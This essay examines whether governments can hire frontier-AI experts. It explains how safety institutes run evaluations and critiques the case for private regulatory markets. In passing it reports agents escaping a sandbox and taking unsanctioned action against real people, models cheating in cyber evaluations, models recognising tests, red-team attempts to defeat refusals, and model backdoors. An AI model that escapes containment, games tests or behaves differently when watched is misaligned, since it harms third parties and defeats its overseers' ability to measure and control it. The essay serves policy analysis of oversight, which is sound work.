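# Can governments hire their own AI experts? The record of the AI safety institutes

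## Testing frontier AI models and the government bodies that do it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. A small number of private companies build such models. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes whose researchers and engineers test these models and tell ministers and officials what the models can do. The institutes' record is evidence of whether a state can employ people who understand frontier AI well enough to check the companies that build it, which matters for any scheme of AI oversight. Some people support regulatory markets, in which AI companies would have to buy oversight from private regulators that government licenses and audits. Their case rests partly on the view that a state cannot employ such people.

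That view combines two claims. The first is that skilled people will not take government jobs, or will not stay in them. The second is that even a well-staffed public body will not come up with the new methods that oversight of AI needs. Evidence on hiring alone does not settle the matter, because a government could fill every post and still have no good tests. Knowing what the staff of these institutes do day to day helps in judging either claim.

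### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In October 2024, the British institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), described its own practice in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers several kinds of test. An invented example shows how the main kind works. A parcel company's website has a search box with a programming flaw that lets a visitor read a stored password. The password opens a second computer on the company's network, and a text file on that computer contains a code word, which the model has to find. Security specialists call this format "capture the flag". AISI uses it extensively, and one advantage is that a machine can score it, since the model either reports the right word or does not.

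Before writing such a task, the team has to decide who might do harm, by what route, and what an AI model would add. AISI calls this risk modelling. Suppose the threat is an amateur criminal who could never get from the search box to the second computer unaided. The instructions to the model should then read like an amateur's, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations with inexperienced users. A professional gang that wants to automate its break-ins would call for a different test. The team also has to be clear about what the task leaves out. The parcel company task tests whether a model can chain together two familiar weaknesses, and a model that fails at this might still write excellent malicious software. AISI found that performance varies greatly from one area of cyber security to another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

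Risk modelling needs people who know how real attackers work, and much of that knowledge is secret. Few machine-learning researchers hold a security clearance, and few intelligence analysts have worked with language models. But governments have an advantage over private evaluators because they already employ the analysts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the American institute, told its outside advisers about a taskforce that pools such people from across the federal government, including the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIST, 2026).

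Domain experts then write the tasks. For the parcel company, this means a penetration tester, someone who breaks into networks with the owner's permission. The tester has to plant a flaw that is realistic, solvable and of known difficulty. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* grades cyber tasks by the human experience they require, from apprentice level to expert level, which typically means more than ten years in the field. Presumably only someone with that much experience can write a convincing expert-level task, and such people are expensive everywhere. The tasks also become less useful over time. A test no longer distinguishes between the best models once they all score highly, and once its solutions appear online, they may end up in a model's training data.

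Experts in other fields have more to do, because there is no code word to find. A biologist who asks a model to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure has to write a rubric that lists what a full or partial answer must contain. The rubric must be precise enough for a second language model to grade answers with it. AISI calibrates these automatic graders against scores from human experts.

Next, engineers build the software that lets the model act. A language model only produces text, so it cannot visit a website by itself. This software, called a "scaffold", gives the model tools, passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and handles errors. A model that works through a task in this way is called an AI agent. The engineers also build a "sandbox", an isolated environment from which the agent should not be able to reach real systems. The parcel company test would need at least three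 simulated machines: the web server, the second computer, and one for the agent to work from. If a faulty setting stops the agent from reaching the website, the agent scores zero and the evaluators learn nothing about the model.

Building test environments is partly ordinary software engineering, and new teams can start from Inspect, a free general framework written by the AI Security Institute (AISI). Making the environments realistic takes more work. To test whether outsiders can hijack an AI agent, NIST staff built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of plausible files. Containment is harder still, because engineers must anticipate how a capable and persistent program might get out. AISI disclosed in 2026 that it had failed to contain agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations, and that they had taken sustained, unsanctioned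 action against real people and organisations. Engineers who can build secure environments quickly have plenty of other job offers.

A first run of the parcel task will probably understate what the model can do. The instructions may confuse the model, the scaffold may cut it off too early, or it may refuse to attack anything. Evaluators therefore spend much of their time on capability elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. They rewrite the instructions, adjust settings, supply better tools, give the model extra training on similar problems, or try to defeat the safeguards that make it refuse. A 2026 study by the AI Security Institute (AISI) showed that raising the usual limits on computing also changes the measured capability. AISI conceded in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker would.

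Elicitation can also produce a score that is too high. If the team tunes its instructions on the parcel task and then reports the score on the same task, the score reflects that tuning. The remedy is to hold some tasks back. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the institutes, recommends a three-way split as a rule of thumb: a handful of items for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent that nobody looks at until the final run. With forty variants of the parcel company, a team might explore on three, tune on twenty-eight and report on the remaining nine. The guide lists failure to separate the sets among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

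Elicitation is the step closest to the daily work of the AI companies. The people who best know how to get the most out of a frontier model are those who have trained one, and most of them work for the firms a government would want to check. The recruitment claim is therefore strongest for elicitation.

A score also needs a human comparison. If a student with a search engine can find the code word in twenty minutes, a model that finds it too has added little to the world's supply of danger. AISI compares models with experts or with novices, depending on the threat; for the amateur criminal, novices are the right group. Even a simple comparison raises awkward choices, such as how long the participants get, whether they may use the internet, and what will make them try hard. A more ambitious design is the human uplift study, which gives one group the model and another only existing tools such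 as internet search, and measures the difference. These studies take a long time, and the tasks have to be harmless while still revealing something about harm. They call for people trained in running experiments on human subjects, a background more common in psychology or medicine than in computer science. The method is still unsettled. The American institute put out a first draft of guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only in November 2026. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now use for AI.)

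The last step is interpreting the result. Suppose the model finds the code word in three of ten attempts at one variant. Its success rate is 30 per cent, but with so few attempts a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. The choice of measure can matter even more. If the true rate is 30 per cent and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. Which figure matters depends on whether a real parcel company would notice the failed attempts. Ten attempts at each of nine variants also can't be treated as ninety independent observations, because some variants are harder than others. To account for such differences, NIST researchers have proposed using a family of statistical models called generalised linear mixed models, and have tried them on data from 22 frontier AI models.

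Someone also has to read the transcripts, because the agent may have found the code word in a file that an engineer left behind by mistake, or looked up the answer online. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating of this general kind in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model may also behave differently when something in the task suggests a test, such as a parcel company with no parcels or customers. The International Network advises evaluators to report any sign of such awareness in a model's output, and warns that a model may recognise a test even if its output doesn't mention it.

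Once a model has been scored, the evaluators have to judge what the score means for the original threat. That takes a person or small group with some understanding of every earlier step. AISI cautions against making strong claims from automated tests alone. In 2024 it also judged the science too immature for an independent evaluation to certify a model as safe.

Deadlines make the work harder. An outside body doing pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating a model before its public release, may have very little time. The tiered approach that AISI was piloting in 2024 allowed one to two weeks for a light automated round, including the report, another one to two weeks for manual work if that round raised concerns, and several weeks for the deepest studies. A team therefore needs to have its penetration tester before the model arrives.

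Governments have no established profession to recruit from. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the American institute's draft guidance on automated tests from January 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network's guide, published six months later, covers how to select, run and debug existing tests, but not how to build new ones or interpret the results. Those two skills arguably depend most on judgement, and for now people learn them mainly by working beside someone experienced. The field's newness weakens one version of the expertise argument, since private evaluators have no long tradition to draw on either, but it also leaves every employer competing for the same few people. NIST ended its March 2026 briefing by asking its advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster.

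### The institutes and their legal powers

The bodies that do this work differ a good deal in what the law lets them do. Most can only test and advise.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was set up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. It has grown into one of the largest teams of its kind. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a government ministry, and it is not a regulator. No Act of Parliament obliges an AI company to hand over a model, and AISI works with developers by agreement. Its influence comes from advising governments rather than intervening itself. It says evaluations give them "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene".

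The American counterpart has had three names. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* traces the creation of the US AI Safety Institute to a 2023 executive order by President Biden. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their writing; Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the text. By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has also changed directors, most recently in July 2026, when the head of NIST took over as acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

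It has stayed throughout inside NIST, a part of the Department of Commerce that works mainly on measurement and technical standards. It is not a regulator either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* gives it the task of making voluntary agreements with developers, helping industry write voluntary standards, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a duty that is unusual for a testing body and has no British equivalent.

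The exception is the EU AI Office, which helps to enforce the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the Office in early 2024 within its department for digital policy. Under the Act, the Commission can demand information from companies that supply general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or appoint experts to do so, and impose fines. The Office also oversees a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. As the International Network notes, the code's chapter on safety and security requires evaluations to meet standards of validity and reproducibility. The Commission therefore needs people who can tell a sound evaluation from a poor one, whoever ran it, and their mistakes have legal consequences that those of AISI's staff do not.

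Four smaller institutes date from 2024, and none is a regulator. Japan's is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea placed its institute in a state-funded electronics laboratory. Canada's belongs to the federal industry department and has the same initials, CAISI, as the American institute's former name. All four countries belong to the International Network, which dates from November 2024 and also includes Australia, France, Kenya, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The Network writes shared guidance on testing and has no authority over companies.

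## The case that governments cannot close the gap themselves

Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026) makes the fullest case that governments cannot oversee AI with their own staff alone. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which builds frontier models. They first circulated the idea as a preprint in December 2019, when both had ties to OpenAI, another frontier developer. The preprint, Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), used commercial drones as its main example. They adopted the present title in an April 2023 version (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), and the law journal *Jurimetrics* published the article in 2026.

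Both of Clark's employers would have to buy oversight under the scheme. The preprint also suggested that OpenAI's safety and policy team could become a start-up selling regulatory services. These ties do not make the premises wrong, but they are a reason to check them carefully.

Proponents argue that overseeing AI takes technical methods that mostly do not exist yet, and that governments struggle to hire the engineers who could develop them. Even if governments succeeded, they argue, public employees would lack the incentives and support to invent anything new. They conclude that the money and talent must come from the private sector, and that the way to attract them is to create a regulatory market.

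### The missing methods

Engineers write the procedure that trains a machine-learning model, but the training produces the rules that turn inputs into outputs, so nobody specifies in advance how the model will behave. The model may also solve problems that its designers cannot, and customers may use it in ways the designers never considered. Hadfield and Clark contrast this with medicines, whose regulators can rely on centuries of statistical method, and with cars, whose regulators have long experience of accidents. They write that AI regulators would need "novel methods that largely do not yet exist".

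They call the result a technical deficit, meaning that AI developers lack detailed requirements for how their systems must perform. Under Canada's toy safety rules, by contrast, a doll fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. A tester can check this with a ruler and a stopwatch. Developers have no comparable test for a "fair" or "robust" AI system, and no system can satisfy all the statistical measures of fairness at once. The international standards bodies have not helped much. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for organisations that build or use AI, requires a business to adopt a policy, set objectives such as fairness and keep records, but lets the business decide how to measure fairness.

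This part of the argument is largely sound, and people inside the public institutes have said similar things about the immaturity of their field. The article's Chinese example fits it less well. China's standards administration has turned the country's 2023 rules on generative AI into numerical thresholds. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer. Hadfield and Clark note that the effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is unknown, and suggest that a one-party state can move faster because it can intervene in companies more directly. A bank of forbidden questions is also much easier to write than a test for bioweapon risk. Still, the example shows a state-backed body producing technical detail without a market in regulation.

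A technical deficit is a gap in the rules, not a shortage of staff. A ministry could in principle hire engineers to write the missing tests, so the argument holds only if its claims about public employees rule that out.

Hadfield and Clark also object to leaving the tests to industry, because private bodies that answer to no electorate would end up making political choices. They call this the democratic deficit. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private organisation, developed safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. Everyone wanted the explosions to stop, so it hardly mattered that engineers made the decisions. But people disagree about how much unequal treatment an automated hiring system should be allowed to produce, and voters cannot remove a standards committee. Voters may not even be able to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500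 for fourteen ISO standards on AI, under a licence that forbids sharing them. They have the same objection to safety work inside AI companies, where managers decide what counts as a good result.

### How a regulatory market would work

In a regulatory market, the government sets the required results, and private regulators develop the methods for achieving them. Each regulator needs a licence, and each AI company must sign a contract with a regulator of its choice. The government audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

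Hadfield and Clark give the example of a government that wants to stop people from using frontier models to make biological weapons. The government would announce when it expected to license independent red-teaming firms, which deliberately attack systems to find their flaws. It would also announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one of these firms. It would then appoint a group of experts to award the licences.

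At first the experts would apply a broad principle. A firm's work would have to justify high confidence that even the best available attacks on a model could not make terrorists better able to produce certain toxins. The experts would decide what counts as "high confidence" and as the best available attacks. They would assess the first applicants on their submissions, re-examine the licensed firms fairly often, and gradually add more specific requirements or numerical thresholds. The authors expect non-profit groups that already test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, to expand with donors' money or to become companies and seek investors.

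Clark and Hadfield expect licensed regulators to compete on cost and efficiency rather than quality, because all of them must meet the government's standard. A red-teaming firm would have a strong incentive to meet the standard more cheaply, but less incentive to look for dangers the standard overlooks, since its clients may gain little from an extra failed test. In the preprint, Clark and Hadfield suggested rewarding better regulators with good publicity or temporary exclusive access to part of the market. Both rewards depend on the government being able to tell which regulators do better work.

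### Whether skilled people would take the jobs

In the preprint, Clark and Hadfield wrote that research on how to regulate takes place mainly in the public sector, where the incentives to join are "muted", and that most of the people who do it have a background in the humanities or social sciences. They gave no source for this, but they did compare budgets. The US National Science Foundation, which funds research across the sciences, spent about $6 billion in 2017, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development. But those figures mostly reflect the cost of building technology, and testing a model costs far less than building one.

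By 2026 the claim had become a passing remark in Hadfield and Clark, who write that recruiting top engineers "is widely seen as an obstacle to effective AI regulation". Their footnote cites only Guihot, Matthew and Suzor's *Nudging Robots* (2017), preceded by "Cf.", which in American legal writing marks a source that supports a related point rather than the point itself. The footnote points to the paper's first page, which contains the abstract. The abstract attributes regulators' weakness to shrinking government resources, the growing power of technology companies and the spread of self-regulation, and does not mention hiring. Guihot and colleagues propose that public regulators engage with the industry and learn enough about it to rank its risks, which assumes that regulators can acquire that knowledge. They wrote in July 2017, more than six years before the United Kingdom set up its institute.

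The claim may be true despite its weak citation, and AI companies obviously pay well. But "widely seen" describes an opinion, and by 2026 governments had more than two years of hiring to examine. Hadfield and Clark mention the founding of the British institute but do not discuss whom it recruited. One of their own footnotes includes an American example that counts against the claim: Paul Christiano, whom they identify as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He had worked at OpenAI and then founded the research centre from which METR emerged. He is also the lead author of the paper they cite for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements to steer a model's behaviour. They call this method an ideal example of the regulatory technology they have in mind.

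One appointment is little evidence that a testing body can hire the dozens of other people it needs. Stronger evidence against the recruitment claim would be a public body that, for several years, filled most of its technical posts with people who had comparable private offers and replaced those who left with people just as good. It would have to do this even in the hardest posts to fill, such as those for elicitation. Total headcount would not be enough to judge the claim, because many of the staff might work on policy or operations. Vacancies that stay open for months would support the claim, as would beginners regularly replacing experienced researchers who leave.

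One successful institute would refute the claim that no government can hire AI experts, but it would not refute the weaker claim that most governments cannot.

### Whether they would invent anything

The argument rests more heavily on its claim about innovation. Hadfield and Clark write that even if governments could recruit top engineers, those engineers would not produce new regulatory technology, because "this is just not what the public sector is good at".

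The argument is mostly about risk and reward. An engineer who devises a better test at a government agency will probably earn the same salary afterwards, while a company founder could sell the test to developers in many countries. Investors can back ten approaches and accept that eight will fail, but an official who spends public money that way has to explain the eight failures to a parliament. Another part of the argument is that people who leave AI companies to start new businesses are likely to bring their technical knowledge with them.

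These claims are plausible but thinly supported. Hadfield and Clark cite only Hadfield's 2017 book, *Rules for a Flat World*, for the claim that governments are not designed to take such risks. They give no example of a public laboratory that tried to develop methods for overseeing AI and failed.

Clark and Hadfield's earlier work contains a case that counts against their argument and does not appear in the 2026 article. Under a 2007 law, a public board in England and Wales approves the bodies that regulate lawyers, and lawyers pay those bodies for their services. Clark and Hadfield presented this system, which then had nine approved regulators, as a close match to their own proposal. They also found that it had produced little new regulation. They blamed the design, because each regulator is tied to a professional title and a solicitor who wants a different regulator would have to retrain.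 That explanation is fair, but it implies that private competition leads to new methods only when a government has designed the market well.

It is also unclear whether people need the prospect of profit to invent tests for AI. The article's own examples of independent testers, METR and Apollo Research, both did their early work as non-profits, with no licensing scheme to guarantee them customers.

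The innovation claim would be seriously weakened if public employees devised a new method for testing or controlling AI, and companies or independent evaluators adopted it because it worked better than what they had. Running other people's tests competently would not count against the claim. A discovery by a university team with a government grant would count for little, since it would mainly show that the state can choose good researchers to fund. The public institutes have produced methods and tools of their own, including AISI's Inspect framework, so the claim can be checked against their record. If a fully staffed institute had used only borrowed methods for several years, that would be good evidence for the claim.

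Perhaps public bodies do innovate, but more slowly than a licensed market would. This weaker version of the argument is harder to test because it requires a comparison with a working market for the oversight of frontier models, and Hadfield and Clark have no example of one.

### The experts that a regulatory market needs

Governments would still have to hire experts under a regulatory market. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need more technical expertise of their own to oversee private regulators, and that the market might ease the recruitment problem without removing it. In the preprint, they asked for well-funded oversight but did not say this explicitly.

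How much expertise a government needs depends partly on what it can observe. It can count accidents involving self-driving cars and use the counts to compare regulators. Attacks with biological weapons are too rare for that. Suppose a careless regulator approves AI models that lead to one attack every twenty years on average. If attacks occur independently, the chance of none in the first five years is e^(−5/20), or about 78 per cent. The careless regulator would therefore usually have the same clean record after five years as a careful one.

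The government's experts would therefore have to judge the regulator's methods. When a red-teaming firm reports that it could not get dangerous help from a model, the model may be safe or the attack may have been weak. The surest way to find out is to attack the model again, at least for a sample of the firm's tests. That requires biologists and people skilled in elicitation, whom a government would also need to test models directly.

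The best reply is that a government would need fewer experts to oversee regulators than to oversee AI companies directly. Hadfield and Clark illustrate this with a government that oversees perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies that build AI systems in some field, though they don't offer these numbers as an estimate. They add that several regulators would give the government several sources of data, and that each would have a reason to expose a rival that cheated.

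The preprint describes an existing scheme with this advantage. A medical device manufacturer can hire one private auditor, whose report counts in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Clark and Hadfield report that by August 2018 the scheme had 2,711 manufacturers and only fourteen auditing organisations, some still on probation. Public officials could concentrate on those fourteen, partly by watching them at work. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to say how well the scheme performed. It is also an easier case than AI, because the auditors check manufacturers against existing standards and do not have to invent a test.

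The saving shrinks when there are few companies to oversee. In an invented example, a government needs 30 experts to understand a field, plus two for each company it checks directly or four for each private regulator it audits. For 1,000 companies, direct oversight takes 2,030 experts, while auditing ten regulators takes 70. For five frontier developers, direct oversight takes 40 experts, and auditing three regulators takes 42. Other assumptions could change which option needs fewer experts in the second case, but most of those experts are the 30 the government needs either way. The reply is therefore strong for the many businesses that use AI in banking or hiring, but weak for frontier models. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that a competitive market of regulators is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a type of AI.

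A defender of the scheme could answer that the basic group might be smaller in a regulatory market, since its members would have to recognise a good method but not invent one. The most coherent form of the argument is probably that governments can hire enough people to judge methods of oversight but need private firms to develop them. This version still depends on the innovation claim, but it requires the recruitment claim to be at least partly false.

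Delegating checks to private companies can fail badly if the government hires too few experts to oversee them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let aircraft manufacturers check much of their own work because the industry had outgrown the agency's capacity to check it all. Clark and Hadfield cite a 2015 report by government inspectors, who found that one FAA official had nearly 400 people to oversee and had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, and Clark and Hadfield blame a lack of FAA oversight. They argue that independent regulators would not have had the conflict of interest that Boeing's employees had. Even so, someone in government would have had to check the regulators' work.

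Having only a few bodies to oversee does not guarantee success either. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised only ten approved credit rating agencies, which is within the range that Clark and Hadfield imagine for AI. They found that it took little enforcement action against them. Part of the problem was that a 2006 law forbade the SEC to regulate the agencies' methods. A government body that licensed AI regulators under a similar law could hire excellent staff and still achieve very little.

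A regulatory market might also make public recruitment harder. Hadfield and Clark want engineers to leave AI companies and found private regulators, which would recruit from the same small pool as the government. These firms could also offer better-paid jobs to the government experts who audit them. Some other proposals would keep a core of experts in public service, supported by private evaluators, but they also depend on the government being able to hire that core.

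## The case that governments can hire the expertise

Many people accept that governments know too little about frontier AI without concluding that private regulators must take over. Some blame small budgets and slow hiring rules, and expect public bodies to do most testing themselves once governments change both. Others would leave most testing to private organisations, but want a core of experts in public service to commission that work and judge its quality.

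### Budgets and hiring rules

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding document, says that governments need to "develop their own sophisticated technical and sociotechnical expertise". At the time, AI companies ran most evaluations of advanced models themselves, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Ministers wanted a tester free of commercial pressure. They also argued that only governments could run national security tests, because such tests depend on very sensitive knowledge.

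The ministers' plan also contradicted the innovation claim. They expected the institute to improve the science of evaluation, build tools such as secure ways to fine-tune models on sensitive data, and take up research that companies and universities had neglected. None of this had been shown in November 2023, but they backed it with priority access to public supercomputers and a promise of steady annual funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

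The AI Security Institute describes itself as "like a startup in the government", with the authority of the state and the expertise and agility of a private company. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had made the same comparison in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). He summed up the first year's work as building "state capacity", the government's own ability to get things done. He believed that government could keep pace with AI only if it released work quickly and then improved it. If he is right, a small unit with unusual freedoms can avoid many of the habits that put engineers off public service.

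But the startup comparison is only a label. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the American institute's recruitment page, also advertises a "startup within government", and at the end of September 2026 it listed all six of the centre's teams as not hiring. That could mean the teams were fully staffed or that the centre had no money to hire.

American advocates emphasize money more. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, called for a larger CAISI after federal agencies were unprepared for two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. Weeks after Mythos was released, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to it. The think tank argues that companies keep much of what they know about frontier models secret, and that the rest circulates among specialists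 who seldom brief policymakers. It wants a public team to produce "answers the market won't", such as whether a foreign model contains a backdoor (a hidden way for someone to take control of it) and how far Chinese developers trail American ones, which matters for export controls.

The Institute for Progress estimated that such a team would cost $84 million a year, compared with CAISI's budget of about $15 million. It based the estimate on the tasks that the Trump administration had given CAISI, conversations with people at evaluation organisations, and staffing at comparable bodies, including the British institute. On this account, the lack of expertise is largely due to a lack of funding.

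The calculation estimates the cost of the posts but does not show that suitable people would fill them. It uses the top of the ordinary federal pay scale as the typical technical salary, and the think tank concedes that senior researchers would have to earn more. It also assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs a major update, so the engineers who built it can move to other work. Tests of frontier models may well become outdated sooner. If they do, the centre will need those engineers permanently, and keeping them will matter more than the estimate implies.

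The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, wants the government to hire AI experts. Yet its paper *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, whose authors support President Trump's programme, calls the federal government "structurally unable to meet these needs", a phrase that defenders of private regulators might like to quote. The needs are foreseeing where AI is heading, assessing its threats to national security, and buying and using it well. The paper blames hiring procedures that rank candidates by rigid formulas, and low pay, since the highest federal salary it cites is about half what a median software engineer earns at an AI company. It also argues that technologists regard government as slow, unrewarding and low in prestige. In 2018, it reports, federal technology specialists over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by four to one.

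By "structurally" they mean rules that Congress and the federal personnel office could change. One reform is already in place. Agencies can fill AI posts through direct-hire authority, a power to appoint people in shortage occupations without the usual competitive ranking. The America First Policy Institute finds that this makes it easier to select candidates but not to attract them. It therefore proposes new powers as well:

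- Agencies could each hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal procedures and pay ranges, as the Pentagon already can with some specialists.
- Congress would help to pay for the US Tech Force, which brings technologists into federal agencies for one or two years, in cohorts of 1,000.
- A part-time reserve would let people work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs.

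The Tech Force drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. That is encouraging for public technology in general but weak evidence about the much smaller group of people who can draw out a frontier model's full ability. The reserve would suit a testing body badly, because a reservist who still works for an AI company could hardly give a credible verdict on that company's model or a rival's. The proposal is to try the reserve first at the Pentagon, which mainly wants to use AI, so the conflict would be smaller there.

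Money alone would not remove every obstacle. Many AI experts hold stock options or other stakes in their employers, and federal conflict-of-interest rules may require them to sell. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), an Institute for Law & AI paper on bringing experts into government quickly in a crisis, notes that selling is unappealing to someone who will serve only briefly, and that restrictions on later work can last long after the job ends. It adds that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to assess specialists. An agency with no experts may therefore struggle to recognise a good one, which is a reason to appoint respected researchers early and let them choose their colleagues.

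Governments can also get round the hiring rules by paying for experts who work outside the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* accepts that federal hiring rules make it hard for the Department of Commerce to recruit and keep top technical people, and proposes a national laboratory. Contractors run most US national laboratories, so the scientists there are not civil servants. With a laboratory of this kind, the recruitment claim would still be partly right, since the state would pay for the experts' work without employing them directly.

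### Why an expert might choose government

No reform on these lists would match what AI companies pay, so the case for public hiring depends on what else governments can offer. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that they will directly influence how governments and companies handle frontier AI, see several models before release, and be able to pursue research "without product pressure".

Geoffrey Irving, a senior recruit who became the institute's chief scientist, had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, before he joined in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he gives two main reasons for the move. He thought that progress on safety was too slow compared with progress in AI, and that governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices when market forces pushed them towards speed. He also expected to have more impact than in a company's safety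 team, because few senior researchers do technical work close to policy. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought the institute was the better choice. When he asked what he would do there, since others were already running evaluations, someone asked for his own ideas, and he filled a whiteboard with them.

Irving's essay appeared on his employer's website and ends by inviting readers to apply, so it is partly an advertisement. It also suggests a limit on government recruitment, because his reasons would appeal to researchers who already worry about the risks of AI, and company safety teams and non-profit evaluators recruit from the same group. Some of those employers can also offer a mission and early access to models. A government's particular advantages are its secret intelligence on threats and direct access to ministers. The Center for a New American Security (2025),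 a defence think tank, similarly argues that private companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentives to manage these risks.

### Experts whom nobody has to heed

A government can hire excellent people and then ignore them, and critics of public hiring can already cite the American institute, CAISI, as an example. In mid-2026, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy news site Transformer, credited CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Yet CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect on the administration's decision to put export controls on two Anthropic models, and neither officials nor AI companies had any legal duty to listen to it. The White House had also removed CAISI's new director after four days.

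This weakens the case that governments can hire experts, as well as the case for expecting results. Influence on policy is one of the main things a public institute can offer recruits instead of money, so one that loses influence may soon find it harder to hire.

The usual reply is that the legislature should write the institute and its duties into law. Transformer reports that a bill in Congress would do this for CAISI, and suggests that the added stability might help the centre attract people. The America First Policy Institute also wants a statute, to stop future administrations from redirecting the centre. But it would have Congress bar the centre from any work on diversity, equity and inclusion, so a law made to protect a technical body can also narrow what it may study.

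A statute can secure a budget and a list of tasks, but it cannot make a president take advice. Like CAISI, the British institute has no regulatory powers, yet Transformer judges it to be more influential. Its chief technology officer also advises the Prime Minister on AI, and it works closely with the country's cyber security agency. These ties probably give it more influence than any formal duty would, though a later government could let them lapse. A statute would therefore protect an institute better against abolition than against neglect.

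### A public core that judges private work

Gillian Hadfield, whose proposal for regulatory markets relies on private invention, also argues that the state has to keep some tasks for itself. She wrote *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* (2026) with Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, the organisation that published the essay. In their proposal, private organisations would supply the technical knowledge, the speed and the incentive to develop better methods. The state would make the choices that need public consent, set minimum requirements for every developer, decide who is liable for harm, and license the organisations that check AI systems.

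They call these licensed bodies independent verification organisations. As in a regulatory market, the government would set the outcomes and let the licence holders choose the methods. The licence holders would first have to submit plans for verifying those outcomes. Hadfield and Freedman point to American stockbrokers, who answer to a private non-profit body that the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises.

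The essay does not describe the licensing officials. But the government could revoke a licence if an organisation's plan proved misleading or if new technology made its methods obsolete, and only someone who knows the current methods would notice either problem. This, together with what Hadfield and Clark accept about overseeing private regulators, amounts to a call for a core of public experts, though perhaps a small one.

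In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar division. They want outside auditors to examine a whole company, including its security and its internal use of AI, with access to confidential information. They credit the British and American institutes with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release, but they doubt that governments can do most of the work, because most have persistent difficulty in "building and retaining the requisite expertise at scale" and in keeping up with the technology. They offer no hiring figures to support this. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which would gain customers under the scheme.

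Brundage and colleagues also argue against leaving all the auditing to government, which already makes the rules, enforces them and uses AI for national security. Adding all the auditing would give one institution a great deal of power over AI, and its mistakes would go unchecked. Private auditors have different incentives and fail in different ways. This argument does not depend on whether the state can recruit experts, so evidence about the institutes' staff will not settle the whole dispute.

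Other advocates of a public core would give it harder work. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), which draws on nine regimes for auditing high-risk industries, recommends that public bodies take part directly in the evaluations that matter most for safety, because the information is sensitive and AI companies' claims are costly to check. These evaluations include "white-box" tests, in which the evaluator can inspect the inside of a model, and "grey-box" tests, which give partial access. Private firms could audit a company's governance and security, and run "black-box" tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Under this plan the state would need fewer people than if it did everything itself, but they would be among the hardest to hire.

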